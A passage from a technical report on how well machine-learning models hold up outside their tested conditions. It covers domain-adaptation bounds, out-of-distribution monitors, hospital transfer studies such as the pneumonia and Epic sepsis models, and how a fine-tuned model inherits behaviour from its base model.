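The day-and-night example shows how loose the bound can be. Two models that agree on every daytime image and disagree on every night image would disagree on 5 percent of the test images and 40 percent of the images in operation, a gap of 35 percentage points. If the class is flexible enough to contain such a pair, the bound is at least 35.3 percent, while the true error rate is 2.06 percent.

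A claim of one failure in 10,000 is much harder to support. If a condition's share of the images changes by more than one in 10,000, and models in the class could disagree about that condition, the change alone can exceed the allowed failure rate. The full theorem also adds a margin for error in estimating the divergence from a limited sample. By the theorem's formula, shrinking that margin to one in 10,000 with 95 percent confidence would take about 90 billion unlabelled images from each domain, even for the simplest class of models.

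Researchers have mostly used such bounds to design training methods, not to calculate guarantees. Breitholtz and Johansson listed 25 papers with such bounds and found that none had computed the full value of its bound. They then calculated four bounds for neural networks that classified handwritten digits and chest X-rays. All four exceeded 100 percent error, so they guaranteed nothing about the networks' accuracy.

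The results improved, and some of the bounds fell below 100 percent, when Breitholtz and Johansson used part of the training data to choose a reference network and measured how far further training moved the model from it. But they had mixed the datasets to ensure overlap, and they assumed perfect weights. In addition, the guarantee applies to a network drawn at random from the neighbourhood of the trained one, not to the trained network itself.

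*Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, November 2026) tightens the standard bound. It uses a different training objective to remove the source error from the bound, leaving λ, a version of the divergence and a small margin. This is an advance in theory, but it would lower the day-and-night detector's bound of more than 35 percent by about a third of a percentage point. Stavropoulos notes that λ still cannot generally be estimated without target labels.

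Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, got much more useful bounds by making a different assumption. They train a second model, the critic, to agree with the original model on source images and disagree with it as much as possible on target images. They assume that the original model does no worse against the true answers than against the critic's. If the critic still disagrees little with the original model on target images, the target error should be low. The resulting bound held in practically every test they ran, including some in which accuracy fell by 70 percentage points.

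The method depends on finding a strong critic. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) proved that the usual ways of training a critic can miss the strongest one even with unlimited data, which would make the bound too optimistic. Their own way of training found more disagreement in almost 80 percent of the cases compared. Even with a perfect critic, Rosenfeld and Garg's formula requires about 750 million images from each domain before its sampling margin falls to 10⁻⁴. The method is better suited to warning that a model's accuracy may drop from 95 to 70 percent than to supporting a safety target.

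### What no algorithm can do

Better mathematics will not remove the need for assumptions. Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, studied three of them:

- Source and target inputs are similar.
- Some model in the class does well on both domains.
- The correct answer for any given input stays the same (covariate shift).

They proved that no algorithm without target labels can be guaranteed to succeed if either of the first two is missing, even when the others are present.

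Similarity between the test data and operation matters even when the correct answers stay the same, as they do when a detector tested in clear weather is used in snow. Some detector could surely handle both conditions. But two detectors can agree on every clear image and disagree on every snowy one, and neither labelled clear images nor unlabelled snowy ones are enough to determine which detector is right.

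The same paper warns that reweighting training data to resemble the target can greatly improve the model in one task and badly damage it in another, even when the two tasks look identical in the available data. Reweighting worked in the night example only because the test contained labelled night images and the error rate at night stayed the same.

Even under strong assumptions, adapting a model to a new domain can require an impractical amount of data. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, showed that the number of examples required can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, although most of the examples can be unlabelled. One popular approach is to train a network so that its internal features look alike in the source and target domains. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*,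 constructed a simple case in which the features match and the model has low error on the source domain but fails on the target.

### An algorithm that can decline

If no algorithm can succeed on every target, it might at least recognise the targets on which it can. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, define an algorithm that receives labelled training examples and unlabelled target examples. It either returns a model or declines. It has to satisfy two conditions, each with high probability:

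- If it returns a model, the model's error on the target is at most ε, a limit chosen in advance.
- If the target inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, it returns a model.

Without the second condition, an algorithm could meet the definition by always declining.

One such algorithm compares the two datasets' averages for each input number, for the product of every pair, and so on up to products of *k* numbers. If any of these averages differ too much, it declines. Otherwise it fits a polynomial to the training data, and the matching averages ensure that the polynomial does about as well on the target.

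Another method works for halfspaces, classifiers that separate two classes with a single flat boundary. The algorithm uses the training data to work out roughly where the boundary must lie, then counts the target examples that fall in the region where it is still uncertain. If there are few, they can add only a little to the classifier's error, whatever their labels.

The approach is attractive because the target inputs can follow any distribution. The training inputs, however, usually have to follow a convenient one, such as a Gaussian (bell curve). Some model in the class also has to label both domains correctly. If none does, the guaranteed error grows in proportion to λ, and Klivans and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable. The test would therefore not detect a new labelling rule for scooter riders.

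Later work extends the approach to more kinds of model. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) gives the first efficient algorithms for neural networks that predict a number. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) covers more complicated combinations of halfspaces.

| Class of models | Assumed distribution of training inputs | Source |
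|---|---|---|
| Halfspaces and intersections of halfspaces | Gaussian, or a similar distribution for some results | Klivans and colleagues |
| Decision trees and small logical formulas | Uniformly random bits | Klivans and colleagues |
| Neural networks of fixed depth whose units respond without sudden jumps | Extreme values are very rare | Chandrasekaran and colleagues |
| Decision trees of halfspaces, and arbitrary functions of several halfspaces | Gaussian or log-concave (a family that includes the Gaussian) | *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* |

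Nothing in this table is close to a detector with millions of parameters that processes photographs. Nobody knows the distribution of road images well enough to check the assumptions, and the algorithms become very slow when ε is small. For general halfspaces with imperfect labels, the running time in the 2023 paper is roughly *d* to the power of 1/ε², where *d* is the number of inputs, so an ε of 10⁻⁴ gives an exponent of about 100 million.

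The algorithms may also decline when the shift is harmless, because they are guaranteed to accept only when nothing has changed. The 2026 paper allows for a small shift θ, but this can add as much as 4√θ to the guaranteed error. Tolerating a shift of 1 percent could add 40 percentage points.

For a car, rejecting individual images would be more useful than rejecting a whole city. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proves that, without assumptions about the training distribution, any efficient algorithm for rejecting whole datasets can be turned into one for rejecting single inputs. Rejecting single inputs was already known to be hard for very simple models, so efficient algorithms of either kind need assumptions about the training data, even for halfspaces. The team avoided these assumptions for halfspaces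 by letting the algorithm request labels for inputs of its choice before it sees the target data.

### Counting everything out of scope as a failure

Safety engineers can avoid predicting how a model will behave in unfamiliar conditions by assuming that it always fails there. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, build a numerical argument on this assumption. In simplified form, it is:

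P(failure) ≤ P(failure given in scope) + P(out of scope)

Statistical testing gives the probability of failure within the system's scope, which is its operational design domain (ODD). No one can draw a representative sample of everything outside the ODD, so the safety argument uses a failure probability of 1 for those inputs. Analysts then need to find out how often the system leaves the ODD, which is easier to study than how it behaves outside it.

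Kläs and colleagues illustrate this with a component that recognises stop signs on public streets in Germany. It may miss at most 0.2 percent of stop signs without giving a warning, and they want 99.99 percent confidence in this claim. If the car never leaves its scope, the component passes with fewer than 149 misses in 100,000 test images. They then add other considerations one at a time:

| Considerations included | Highest in-scope failure rate allowed |
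|---|---|
| Testing alone | 0.20% |
| One image in 2,000 is out of scope | 0.15% |
| A monitor catches at least 30% of in-scope failures | 0.21% |
| A GPS check catches 99% of use outside Germany, which accounts for half of all out-of-scope use | 0.25% |
| One test label in 1,000 is wrong | 0.15% |

The numbers are invented, but they show how much each piece of evidence matters. An out-of-scope rate of one in 2,000 uses up a quarter of the allowance. If the total target were 10⁻⁴, the same rate would be five times the allowance, however well the detector performed within its scope.

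The argument has two weaknesses. First, the out-of-scope rate usually depends partly on expert judgement. Kläs and colleagues accept this and recommend pessimistic estimates. Second, they expect the rate to rise over time as signs, buildings and road users change.

The other weakness is the boundary of the scope. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) distinguishes inputs outside the ODD from inputs that are inside it but unfamiliar to the model. A Chinese road sign is outside the ODD of a car built for Europe. Snow might be inside the ODD but missing from the training data. If it is also missing from the test data, neither the measured in-scope failure rate nor the out-of-scope rate includes it. To close this gap, engineers should define the scope in this calculation as the conditions that the test data represent. The test results must also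 reflect how often those conditions occur, so they still need reweighting if night driving rises from 5 to 40 percent.

### How much a monitor catches

A runtime monitor that detects out-of-scope inputs can reduce the second term, provided the car can respond safely to an alarm. If the monitor misses a fraction *m* of those inputs, the term becomes *m* × P(out of scope).

Some monitors use direct measurements, such as GPS for location or a clock for time of day, while others have to interpret the scene. The National Academies committee gives the example of a car that is allowed to drive itself only on freeways, by day and in good weather. If the car uses a camera and a learned model to check for fog, that check will also make mistakes.

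The most general monitors are out-of-distribution detectors, which try to recognise any input unlike the training data. Researchers usually set them to accept 95 percent of normal images, then measure how many unfamiliar images they also accept. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) built a deliberately hard test from 655 mislabelled ImageNet photographs that show none of the dataset's 1,000 categories, such as a Denison barb, a fish labelled as an electric ray. They tried 21 detection methods on each of eight image classifiers trained for those categories. The best method for each classifier still accepted between 64.4 and 80.2 percent of the unfamiliar images. No system of any kind in the study accepted fewer than 51 percent.

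Miss rates are lower on more ordinary tests but vary widely. *DAVIS* (Hassan et al., 2026) reports results for nine existing methods, averaged over five standard test sets. With the DenseNet-121 network, these methods missed between 32 and 74 percent of unfamiliar images. The best of them, ASH-S, missed 99 percent with another network, EfficientNet-b0. A good result with one network therefore does not show that the same method will work with another.

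Suppose one input in 1,000 is out of scope. The table shows how much these miss rates would leave in the bound, compared with a total target of 1 × 10⁻⁴:

| Monitor | Out-of-scope inputs missed | Contribution to the bound |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 10 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Best result for a trained classifier in Rozumnyi and colleagues | 64.4% | 6.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Best result for DenseNet-121 in Hassan et al. | 32.3% | 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
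| GPS check, if leaving the country were the only way out of scope | 1% | 0.1 × 10⁻⁴ |

The general detectors improve the bound by a factor of between 1.5 and 3, which is not nearly enough here. They also reject 5 percent of normal images, which at ten images a second means a false alarm every two seconds on average. *ICONIC-444* (2026), which introduces a dataset of 3.1 million images for testing such detectors, argues that practical systems should accept 99 percent of normal inputs. Existing methods perform even worse at that setting.

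Engineers cannot use these miss rates in a safety case, because the unfamiliar images in a benchmark are not a sample of what a car will meet. Kläs and colleagues argue that there is no reasonable way to justify a miss rate for such advanced detectors. Engineers can measure false alarms on normal data, but they have no representative abnormal data for measuring misses. The team recommends using these detectors as a last line of defence and leaving them out of the calculation. This seems right, because a monitor with an unknown miss rate may still prevent accidents, but the only defensible value for *m* is 1.

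Monitors that predict the model's own mistakes are easier to evaluate, because engineers can collect labelled mistakes within the scope. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) trained a monitor to recognise images in which a detector would miss a person. On ordinary photographs, the detector alone found 64.3 percent of the people. It found about 65 percent in the images accepted by three general out-of-distribution methods, and 84.5 percent in those accepted by the specialised monitor, although the last figure excludes everyone in the images that monitor rejected.

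The specialised monitor lost most of that advantage when the images changed. Across six unfamiliar types of image, including cartoons, sketches and bad weather, it averaged 34.2 percent, compared with 32.8 percent for the best of the three general methods. The monitor is therefore better evidence for the in-scope term of the bound than for the out-of-scope term.

Engineers may do better to measure how often the system leaves its scope. They can take a random sample of images from real driving and have people check whether each one shows conditions that the test data represent. The reviewers don't have to decide whether the detector was right. By the 3/*p* rule, 30,000 independent images with none out of scope would support a claim that the rate is below one in 10,000. The images have to come from the roads and seasons in which the car will operate. The rate can rise as those roads change,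 so engineers would have to keep repeating the check while the system is in use.

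## How do models perform at new sites and in new conditions?

Theory guarantees little about how a model will perform outside the conditions it was tested in, so engineers also need evidence of how models have performed in new conditions. Medicine has some of the best records, because researchers can run one model on patients from several hospitals and compare the results. Most of these studies report the AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

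### A pneumonia detector that recognised the hospital

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes neural networks trained on chest X-rays. The 158,323 images came from three US sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 percent of the Mount Sinai images, but in 1.2 percent of the NIH images and 1.0 percent of the Indiana images.

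A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images together had an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from those two hospitals and 0.815 in Indiana. The 0.931 is misleading because much of it came from telling the two hospitals apart. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without looking at the X-rays, gives an AUC of 0.861. When the hospitals were scored separately, the network's AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH, so it did no worse in Indiana than at either of them.

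Another network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9 percent of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. It used the metal tokens that staff place in the corner of an X-ray, but most other parts of the image also indicated the hospital. Within Mount Sinai, a network separated emergency patients from ward patients without error. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with inverted colours. The researchers noticed the inversion only when they looked through the images by hand.

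To test whether the networks exploited this, Zech and colleagues assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5 percent of the patients had pneumonia, but the share of those cases that came from each hospital varied.

| Pneumonia rate at NIH / Mount Sinai | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
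| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

Every increase in the home score came with a lower score in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise, since only 39 of the 3,807 images showed pneumonia, but the pattern is hard to explain in any other way. The balanced set produced the lowest home score, but it was the only score that did not drop much in Indiana. In a safety case, therefore, pooling data from several sites does not by itself make a test more trustworthy. Engineers should also report the results for each site separately and keep at least one site out of training.

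### Two versions of a sepsis model

Epic Systems, which sells software for hospital records, released a model in 2018 that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The AUC was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. The model missed 67 percent of the patients who developed sepsis, yet raised alerts for 18 percent of all patients.

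In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributes the gap to Epic's labels. Epic used billing codes to decide who had sepsis, although hospitals bill differently, and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognised. The Michigan team used a stricter definition and ignored alerts that came after clinicians had acted. The drop from Epic's figures to 0.63 therefore reflects both a better test and the move to a new hospital.

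Conditions can also change within one hospital. Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, because nurses said there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* names the new mix of patients as a possible cause, but adds that even accurate alerts can disrupt an overstretched hospital. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) tested a model that detects COVID-19 in chest X-rays, using two groups of patients from one institution. The AUC was 0.76 for the group that supplied the training data and 0.67 for the other, whose data the institution had collected over a longer period.

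In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which each hospital can fine-tune on its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems, all of which had fine-tuned the new version. The old version ran silently, so the team could compare the two on the same patients. The new version did better at every site, with an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

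| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who develop sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the study | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

This is progress, and the new figures agree with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported from its own tests. But every site had fine-tuned the model, so Wong and colleagues cannot say how the original would have performed, and the figures do not show that a model can move unchanged from one hospital to another.

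The second row of the table matters most to a hospital about to start using the model. Scores run from 0 to 100, and a threshold of 14 at Michigan catches the same share of cases as a threshold of 37 at Emory. If Michigan used Emory's threshold, it would miss more cases.

The last row also needs explaining. Epic advises against using the score during a patient's first hour unless the results of a standard blood count are available. The study therefore left out patients who developed sepsis within that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up 30.1 percent of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If the model gives no usable warning for them, a threshold that catches 60 percent of the remaining cases catches only about 42 percent of the total. The model's value can therefore depend as much on the speed of the hospital's laboratory as on the model's accuracy.

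Wong and colleagues suggest that the new version is better at finding sepsis that patients already have when they arrive than sepsis that develops on the ward. The AUC was highest at Emory and MetroHealth, where most cases began in the emergency department. It was lower at Michigan and Oregon, which treat more complicated patients, who stay longer.

*Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression* (2026), a review of sepsis treatment, reports that a model called Sepsis Watch performed strongly in several health systems, but says such results are uncommon.

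### Rankings travel better than thresholds

Some recent models lose little accuracy at new hospitals, at least as measured by AUC. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two networks on NIH chest X-rays and tested them at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. For the better network, the average AUC over the eight findings labelled at both NIH and Stanford fell from 0.857 to 0.824. Over the ten findings that could be compared with Hanoi, it rose from 0.829 to 0.893.

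This network has the same basic design as Zech's and was also trained on NIH images, so a better architecture doesn't explain the result. The labels may explain part of it, because software extracted the NIH labels from written reports, whereas five radiologists agreed on the labels used to test the Hanoi images. A model can appear to improve at a new site simply because the test labels there contain fewer errors.

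The thresholds, which Chapagai and colleagues had chosen on NIH images, did much worse. At NIH, the better network flagged 42.4 percent of the patients with oedema (fluid in the lungs). At Stanford it flagged only one of 121 (0.8 percent), even though its AUC for oedema there was still above 0.82.

A model can have the same AUC at a new hospital and still fail to detect sick patients, because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a model scores sick patients at about 0.6 and healthy ones at about 0.3, and the threshold is 0.5. If every score is 0.2 lower at the new hospital, the order and the AUC are unchanged, but the model no longer flags anyone. This failure would not be visible in a safety case that cites only the AUC as evidence of transfer.

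The same thing could happen to a pedestrian detector. SMIRK's developers set its confidence threshold on validation images from one simulated countryside. If dim light made every pedestrian slightly less distinct, the detector might still score pedestrians above empty road, but many of those scores could fall below the threshold. A few hundred labelled images from the new conditions would reveal a collapse as severe as the one for oedema, but would be too few to support a claimed failure rate of one in 10,000.

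Chapagai and colleagues also tested a popular safeguard, a heat map showing which parts of the image influenced the answer. It is meant to help doctors notice when the model relies on the wrong part of the image. They measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest and used this to predict which answers were wrong. Adding this measure to the model's confidence improved error detection by at most about 0.01 AUC. For one network, maps concentrated on the chest went with slightly more errors at NIH but fewer in Hanoi, so a runtime monitor that had learned the NIH pattern performed worse in Hanoi.

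Performance fell more for other recent models. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Machine Learning for Type 2 Diabetes Risk Prediction* (2026) reports that a risk model's AUC fell from 0.794 to 0.717 on data from a separate US health survey. Diabetes was less common in the survey, and the respondents differed in other ways. They also reported their own diagnoses, whereas laboratory tests had confirmed those in the original data.

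A model may also score lower at a new hospital because the patients there are different, rather than because it fails on everyone. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) separates these explanations by measuring how closely each new patient resembles those in the development data. Prediction errors were larger for patients who resembled them less. A hospital could use such a result to restrict the model to patients like those in the development data, much as an operational design domain restricts a self-driving car to certain roads.

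### Medical foundation models

A foundation model is a large pre-trained model meant as a starting point for many tasks. Several now exist for pathology, where they analyse images of stained tissue. Their training data often come from many laboratories, so developers might hope that the models ignore differences between laboratories.

The strongest evidence that a model can perform well at new sites comes from *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model* (Campanella, Kumar and colleagues, 2025). The team fine-tuned an open foundation model on 5,174 slides from one New York cancer centre to detect mutations in the EGFR gene, which determine which drug a lung cancer patient should receive first. The AUC was 0.847 on 1,742 other slides from the same centre and 0.870 on 1,484 slides from elsewhere. The team then ran the model on new patients at the home centre without showing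 doctors the results, and the AUC was 0.890.

The AUC did not drop overall, but it varied by hospital. It was 0.772 on 95 slides from a hospital in Sweden and 0.808 on 76 from one in Munich. Only 984 of the 1,484 external slides are distinct, because the team scanned one group of slides on up to three machines and counted each scan. The type of sample mattered more than the hospital. At the home centre, the AUC was 0.90 for samples from the original tumour and 0.75 for samples from places where the cancer had spread. The AUC would therefore be higher on an external dataset with a larger share of original-tumour samples, even if nothing else differed. The trial on new patients used only original tumours, so its AUC of 0.890 is best compared with 0.90.

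Campanella and colleagues propose that laboratories skip a rapid genetic test when the model is very confident, which at one setting they considered means a score below 0.004 or above 0.999. They chose these thresholds using the home centre's patients and tested them on later patients there. Given the oedema result, a second hospital would be wise to recheck the thresholds, especially since scores for the same slides on two different scanners were imperfectly correlated (0.83 to 0.94).

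Other studies show that pathology foundation models still recognise which hospital an image came from. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten models on 2,000 small images of five cancers from five medical centres. For each image, they found the 50 others that the model represented most similarly, then divided the number showing the same cancer by the number from the same centre. A ratio above 1 means that similarly represented images share a cancer more often than a centre. Only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2.

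With another model, Phikon-v2, a simple classifier identified the centre correctly in 99.3 percent of cases and the cancer in 83 percent. When a method based on similar images gave the wrong cancer, the most similar images of that cancer came from the patient's own centre in more than 95 percent of cases, compared with the 20 percent expected if the centre had no influence. Much larger models therefore still had the pneumonia detector's weakness seven years later.

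However, Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026) found in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* that twelve pathology foundation models performed better than older networks on altered images and unfamiliar data, although the largest were no better than the medium-sized ones. Further training can reduce the influence of the centre. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that such training raised a robustness index by 0.05 to 0.37 for every model tested, with little loss in the ability to tell tissues apart. But an earlier comparison of 20 models by Kömen and colleagues, summarised in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), found that correcting both the images and the models' internal representations did not eliminate the drop in performance between centres.

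A model that copes with one kind of variation may still fail on another. In *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification*, Hua and Zhou (2026) recoloured images from a public dataset to imitate five laboratories with different stains. Their method had an AUC of 0.906 on simulated laboratories that it had not seen in training. On real images from 150 patients at other institutions, neither it nor any other method they compared did better than chance. The real images showed tissue at a different scale, which the recolouring had not imitated. Hua and Zhou report both results and warn against treating such simulations as estimates of performance in use.

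In radiology, pre-training gives a modest advantage. *nnFoundation* (2026) compares a pre-trained model with one trained from scratch at outlining structures in 3D scans from outside partners. When both had a tenth of the local training data, the pre-trained model's average overlap with the correct outline was 0.637, compared with 0.595 for the one trained from scratch. With a fifth of the data, the lead shrank from 0.042 to 0.019. Scores varied far more than this between datasets, so pre-training is a poor predictor of how well a model will do at a particular hospital.

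In these studies, the loss in ranking is now sometimes small, particularly when developers have varied data or fine-tune locally. But the studies cover different diseases and use different labels, so they don't establish a general trend. None of them justifies skipping local testing at a new hospital.

### Accuracy on the line

When researchers plot each model's accuracy on its original test against its accuracy on shifted data, the points often lie close to a straight line, a pattern called "accuracy on the line". All the models may do worse on the new data, but the one that did best on the original test usually still does best. Chapagai and colleagues' two networks fit the pattern, since the one with the higher average AUC at NIH was also ahead at Stanford and in Hanoi.

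The pattern helps developers choose between models. To predict the chosen model's accuracy in a new setting, they also need results from that setting to find out where the line lies.

Models that are more accurate on the original data usually do better on new data too, but this pattern can reverse. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) describes an experiment with handwritten digits that the researchers had coloured so that colour usually indicated the right answer. They also made some of the training labels wrong. On new data, where colour was a less reliable clue, the models with the highest original accuracy did worst. The usual pattern returned when the researchers removed the wrong labels or stopped training before the models had fitted them. They also found the reversal in satellite images.

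*Understanding Domain Generalization* (2024) helps explain why wrong labels matter. It distinguishes features that always indicate the answer, such as a digit's shape, from misleading ones, such as its colour, and from irrelevant details that a large network can use to memorise individual images. When the labels are correct, shape is enough to fit the training data. But if a quarter of the labels are wrong, shape matches the label in only 75 percent of images, while colour might match it in 85 percent. To fit the training data perfectly, a network that relies on shape then has to memorise the other 25 percent of images, while one that relies on colour has to memorise only 15 percent. Relying on colour also gives a higher score on a test with the same flaws. If colour is unrelated to the answer at a new site and there are two possible answers, the network that relies on colour is right half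 the time.

Hospital data can easily combine the two conditions, because software that reads reports makes labelling mistakes and the look of the image reveals the hospital. In the pneumonia experiment, the ranking of the five networks reversed completely in Indiana, so a developer who picked the network with the highest home test score would have picked the worst one for Indiana. The experiment is not quite a test of accuracy on the line, because each network had its own home test with its own split of pneumonia cases. Still, before relying on accuracy on the line, engineers should check a sample of the labels and look for anything in the images that reveals where they came from.

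### Equal scores, different models

Even a perfect test set from the original setting may not be enough to choose a model. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the original test but behave differently in use. For example, one network might recognise pedestrians by their legs and another by their heads. Both would pass a test in which everyone is in full view, but only the second would detect people whose legs are hidden by parked cars.

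Classifiers built on two of the pathology models, Phikon and its successor Phikon-v2, identified the type of cancer almost equally well, with accuracies of 82.9 and 83.0 percent. But Phikon scored 0.84 on de Jong and colleagues' index and Phikon-v2 only 0.74, which means the newer model depends more on the medical centre. A buyer who saw only the accuracies would have had no reason to suspect this. The experiment did not include a sixth centre, so it does not show how much this dependence would reduce accuracy at a new site.

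Engineers can add tests that distinguish between such models, for example by measuring performance at each site or on partly hidden pedestrians. This works only for differences that somebody thinks to test.

### Right once or right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested much smaller changes than a new hospital or a different scanner. The team wrote 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. The questions are grouped into 136 families of four, and those within a family differ in details such as names, the order of clauses or the layout of an image. The team gave every question six times to each of 18 language models, then estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in a row.

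| Model | Right on one try | Same question right four times | Whole family right 16 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |

These five models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try, but the average in the last column is 86 percent. Some decline is inevitable when a model has to be right 16 times, but its size depends on how the errors are distributed. A model that scores 97 percent in a single-run test would be right all 16 times in only 61 percent of families if each answer had an independent 3 percent chance of being wrong. That figure would rise to about 89 percent if the model always failed the same 3 percent of questions and never failed the rest.

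Engineers can reduce random errors by asking each question three times and taking the majority answer, which lowers a 3 percent error rate to about 0.3 percent. This does not help if the model fails the same questions every time. Kelly and colleagues found that, averaged over the 18 models, each kind of error accounts for about half of the shortfall.

Small changes in a question had large effects. In most of the question families that gave the twelve best models any trouble, only one question did so. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, with 78 wrong answers out of 108. The other three versions together produced 11 wrong answers out of 324. A test set with only one of those three versions would have made nearly every model appear able to do the task. Models from different companies also tended to fail on the same version, so using a second model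 as a check gives less protection than their separate error rates imply. Littlewood and Strigini warned of a similar problem with separately written software.

Models with similar total scores can have different weaknesses. Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Claude Sonnet 5.5 were right on 92.5 and 91.7 percent of single tries, respectively. On the stricter measure, Gemini scored 93 percent on mathematical and symbolic tasks and Claude scored 85 percent, while on visual tasks Claude scored 56 percent and Gemini 48 percent. Overall, difficulty with vision caused 73 percent of wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with vision than with text.

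Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so these percentages do not estimate how often models fail in everyday use. The percentages also do not show that people are more reliable. Individual people answered 90.8 percent of the original questions correctly, below the best models' single-try scores, and nobody asked them the same question repeatedly.

The results show that a single-run score cannot support a claim that a model handles a particular case reliably. Even if a model answers a question correctly six times out of six, the zero-failure calculation gives 95 percent confidence only that it fails on that question less than 39 percent of the time. Repeating the question thousands of times would lower that figure, but only for that exact wording. To support a claim about a type of input, engineers need many independently chosen variants of it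 and enough repeats to tell random errors from consistent ones.

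## What does a fine-tuned model inherit from the model it started from?

Several models that did well in hospitals, such as the New York mutation detector and Epic's updated sepsis model, were fine-tuned from models that others had trained. The fine-tuning data account for only part of such a model's behaviour. The rest comes from the starting model, and may include useful knowledge of conditions missing from the new data, or faults that the new tests can't reveal.

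### Three ways to adapt a network

The early layers of an image network respond to simple patterns such as edges and textures, which are useful for almost any task, and later layers combine these into more specific patterns such as wheels or faces. The second-to-last layer produces a list of numbers called features, often about 2,000. The last layer, or head, multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to get a score for each class. A carmaker can therefore take a network that recognises 1,000 kinds of object, replace the head, and train the new head to recognise pedestrians.

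The developers also have to decide how much of the rest to retrain:

- **Only the last layer** (linear probing). The features stay exactly as they were. If a pedestrian and a statue have the same features, no new head can tell them apart.
- **All the weights** (full fine-tuning). The features change along with the head, so the network can learn distinctions that the original could not make.
- **A small added set.** The original weights *W* stay fixed, and training adds a correction Δ*W*, so that a layer computes *Wx* + Δ*Wx*. In LoRA, a popular method of this kind, Δ*W* is the product of two thin matrices. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, that might mean training 16,000 numbers instead of a million. The features can change, but in far fewer ways.

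### What the target data leave alone

Suppose a simple detector computes its score as *w*₁ × (human outline) + *w*₂ × (reflective material), and training on the source data gave it the weights 1 and 3. For each new example, fine-tuning changes each weight in proportion to its input. If the target data contain no reflective material, the second input is always zero, so *w*₂ stays at 3 however long fine-tuning lasts.

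Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, prove a general version of this for logistic regression, a classifier that adds up weighted inputs in the same way:

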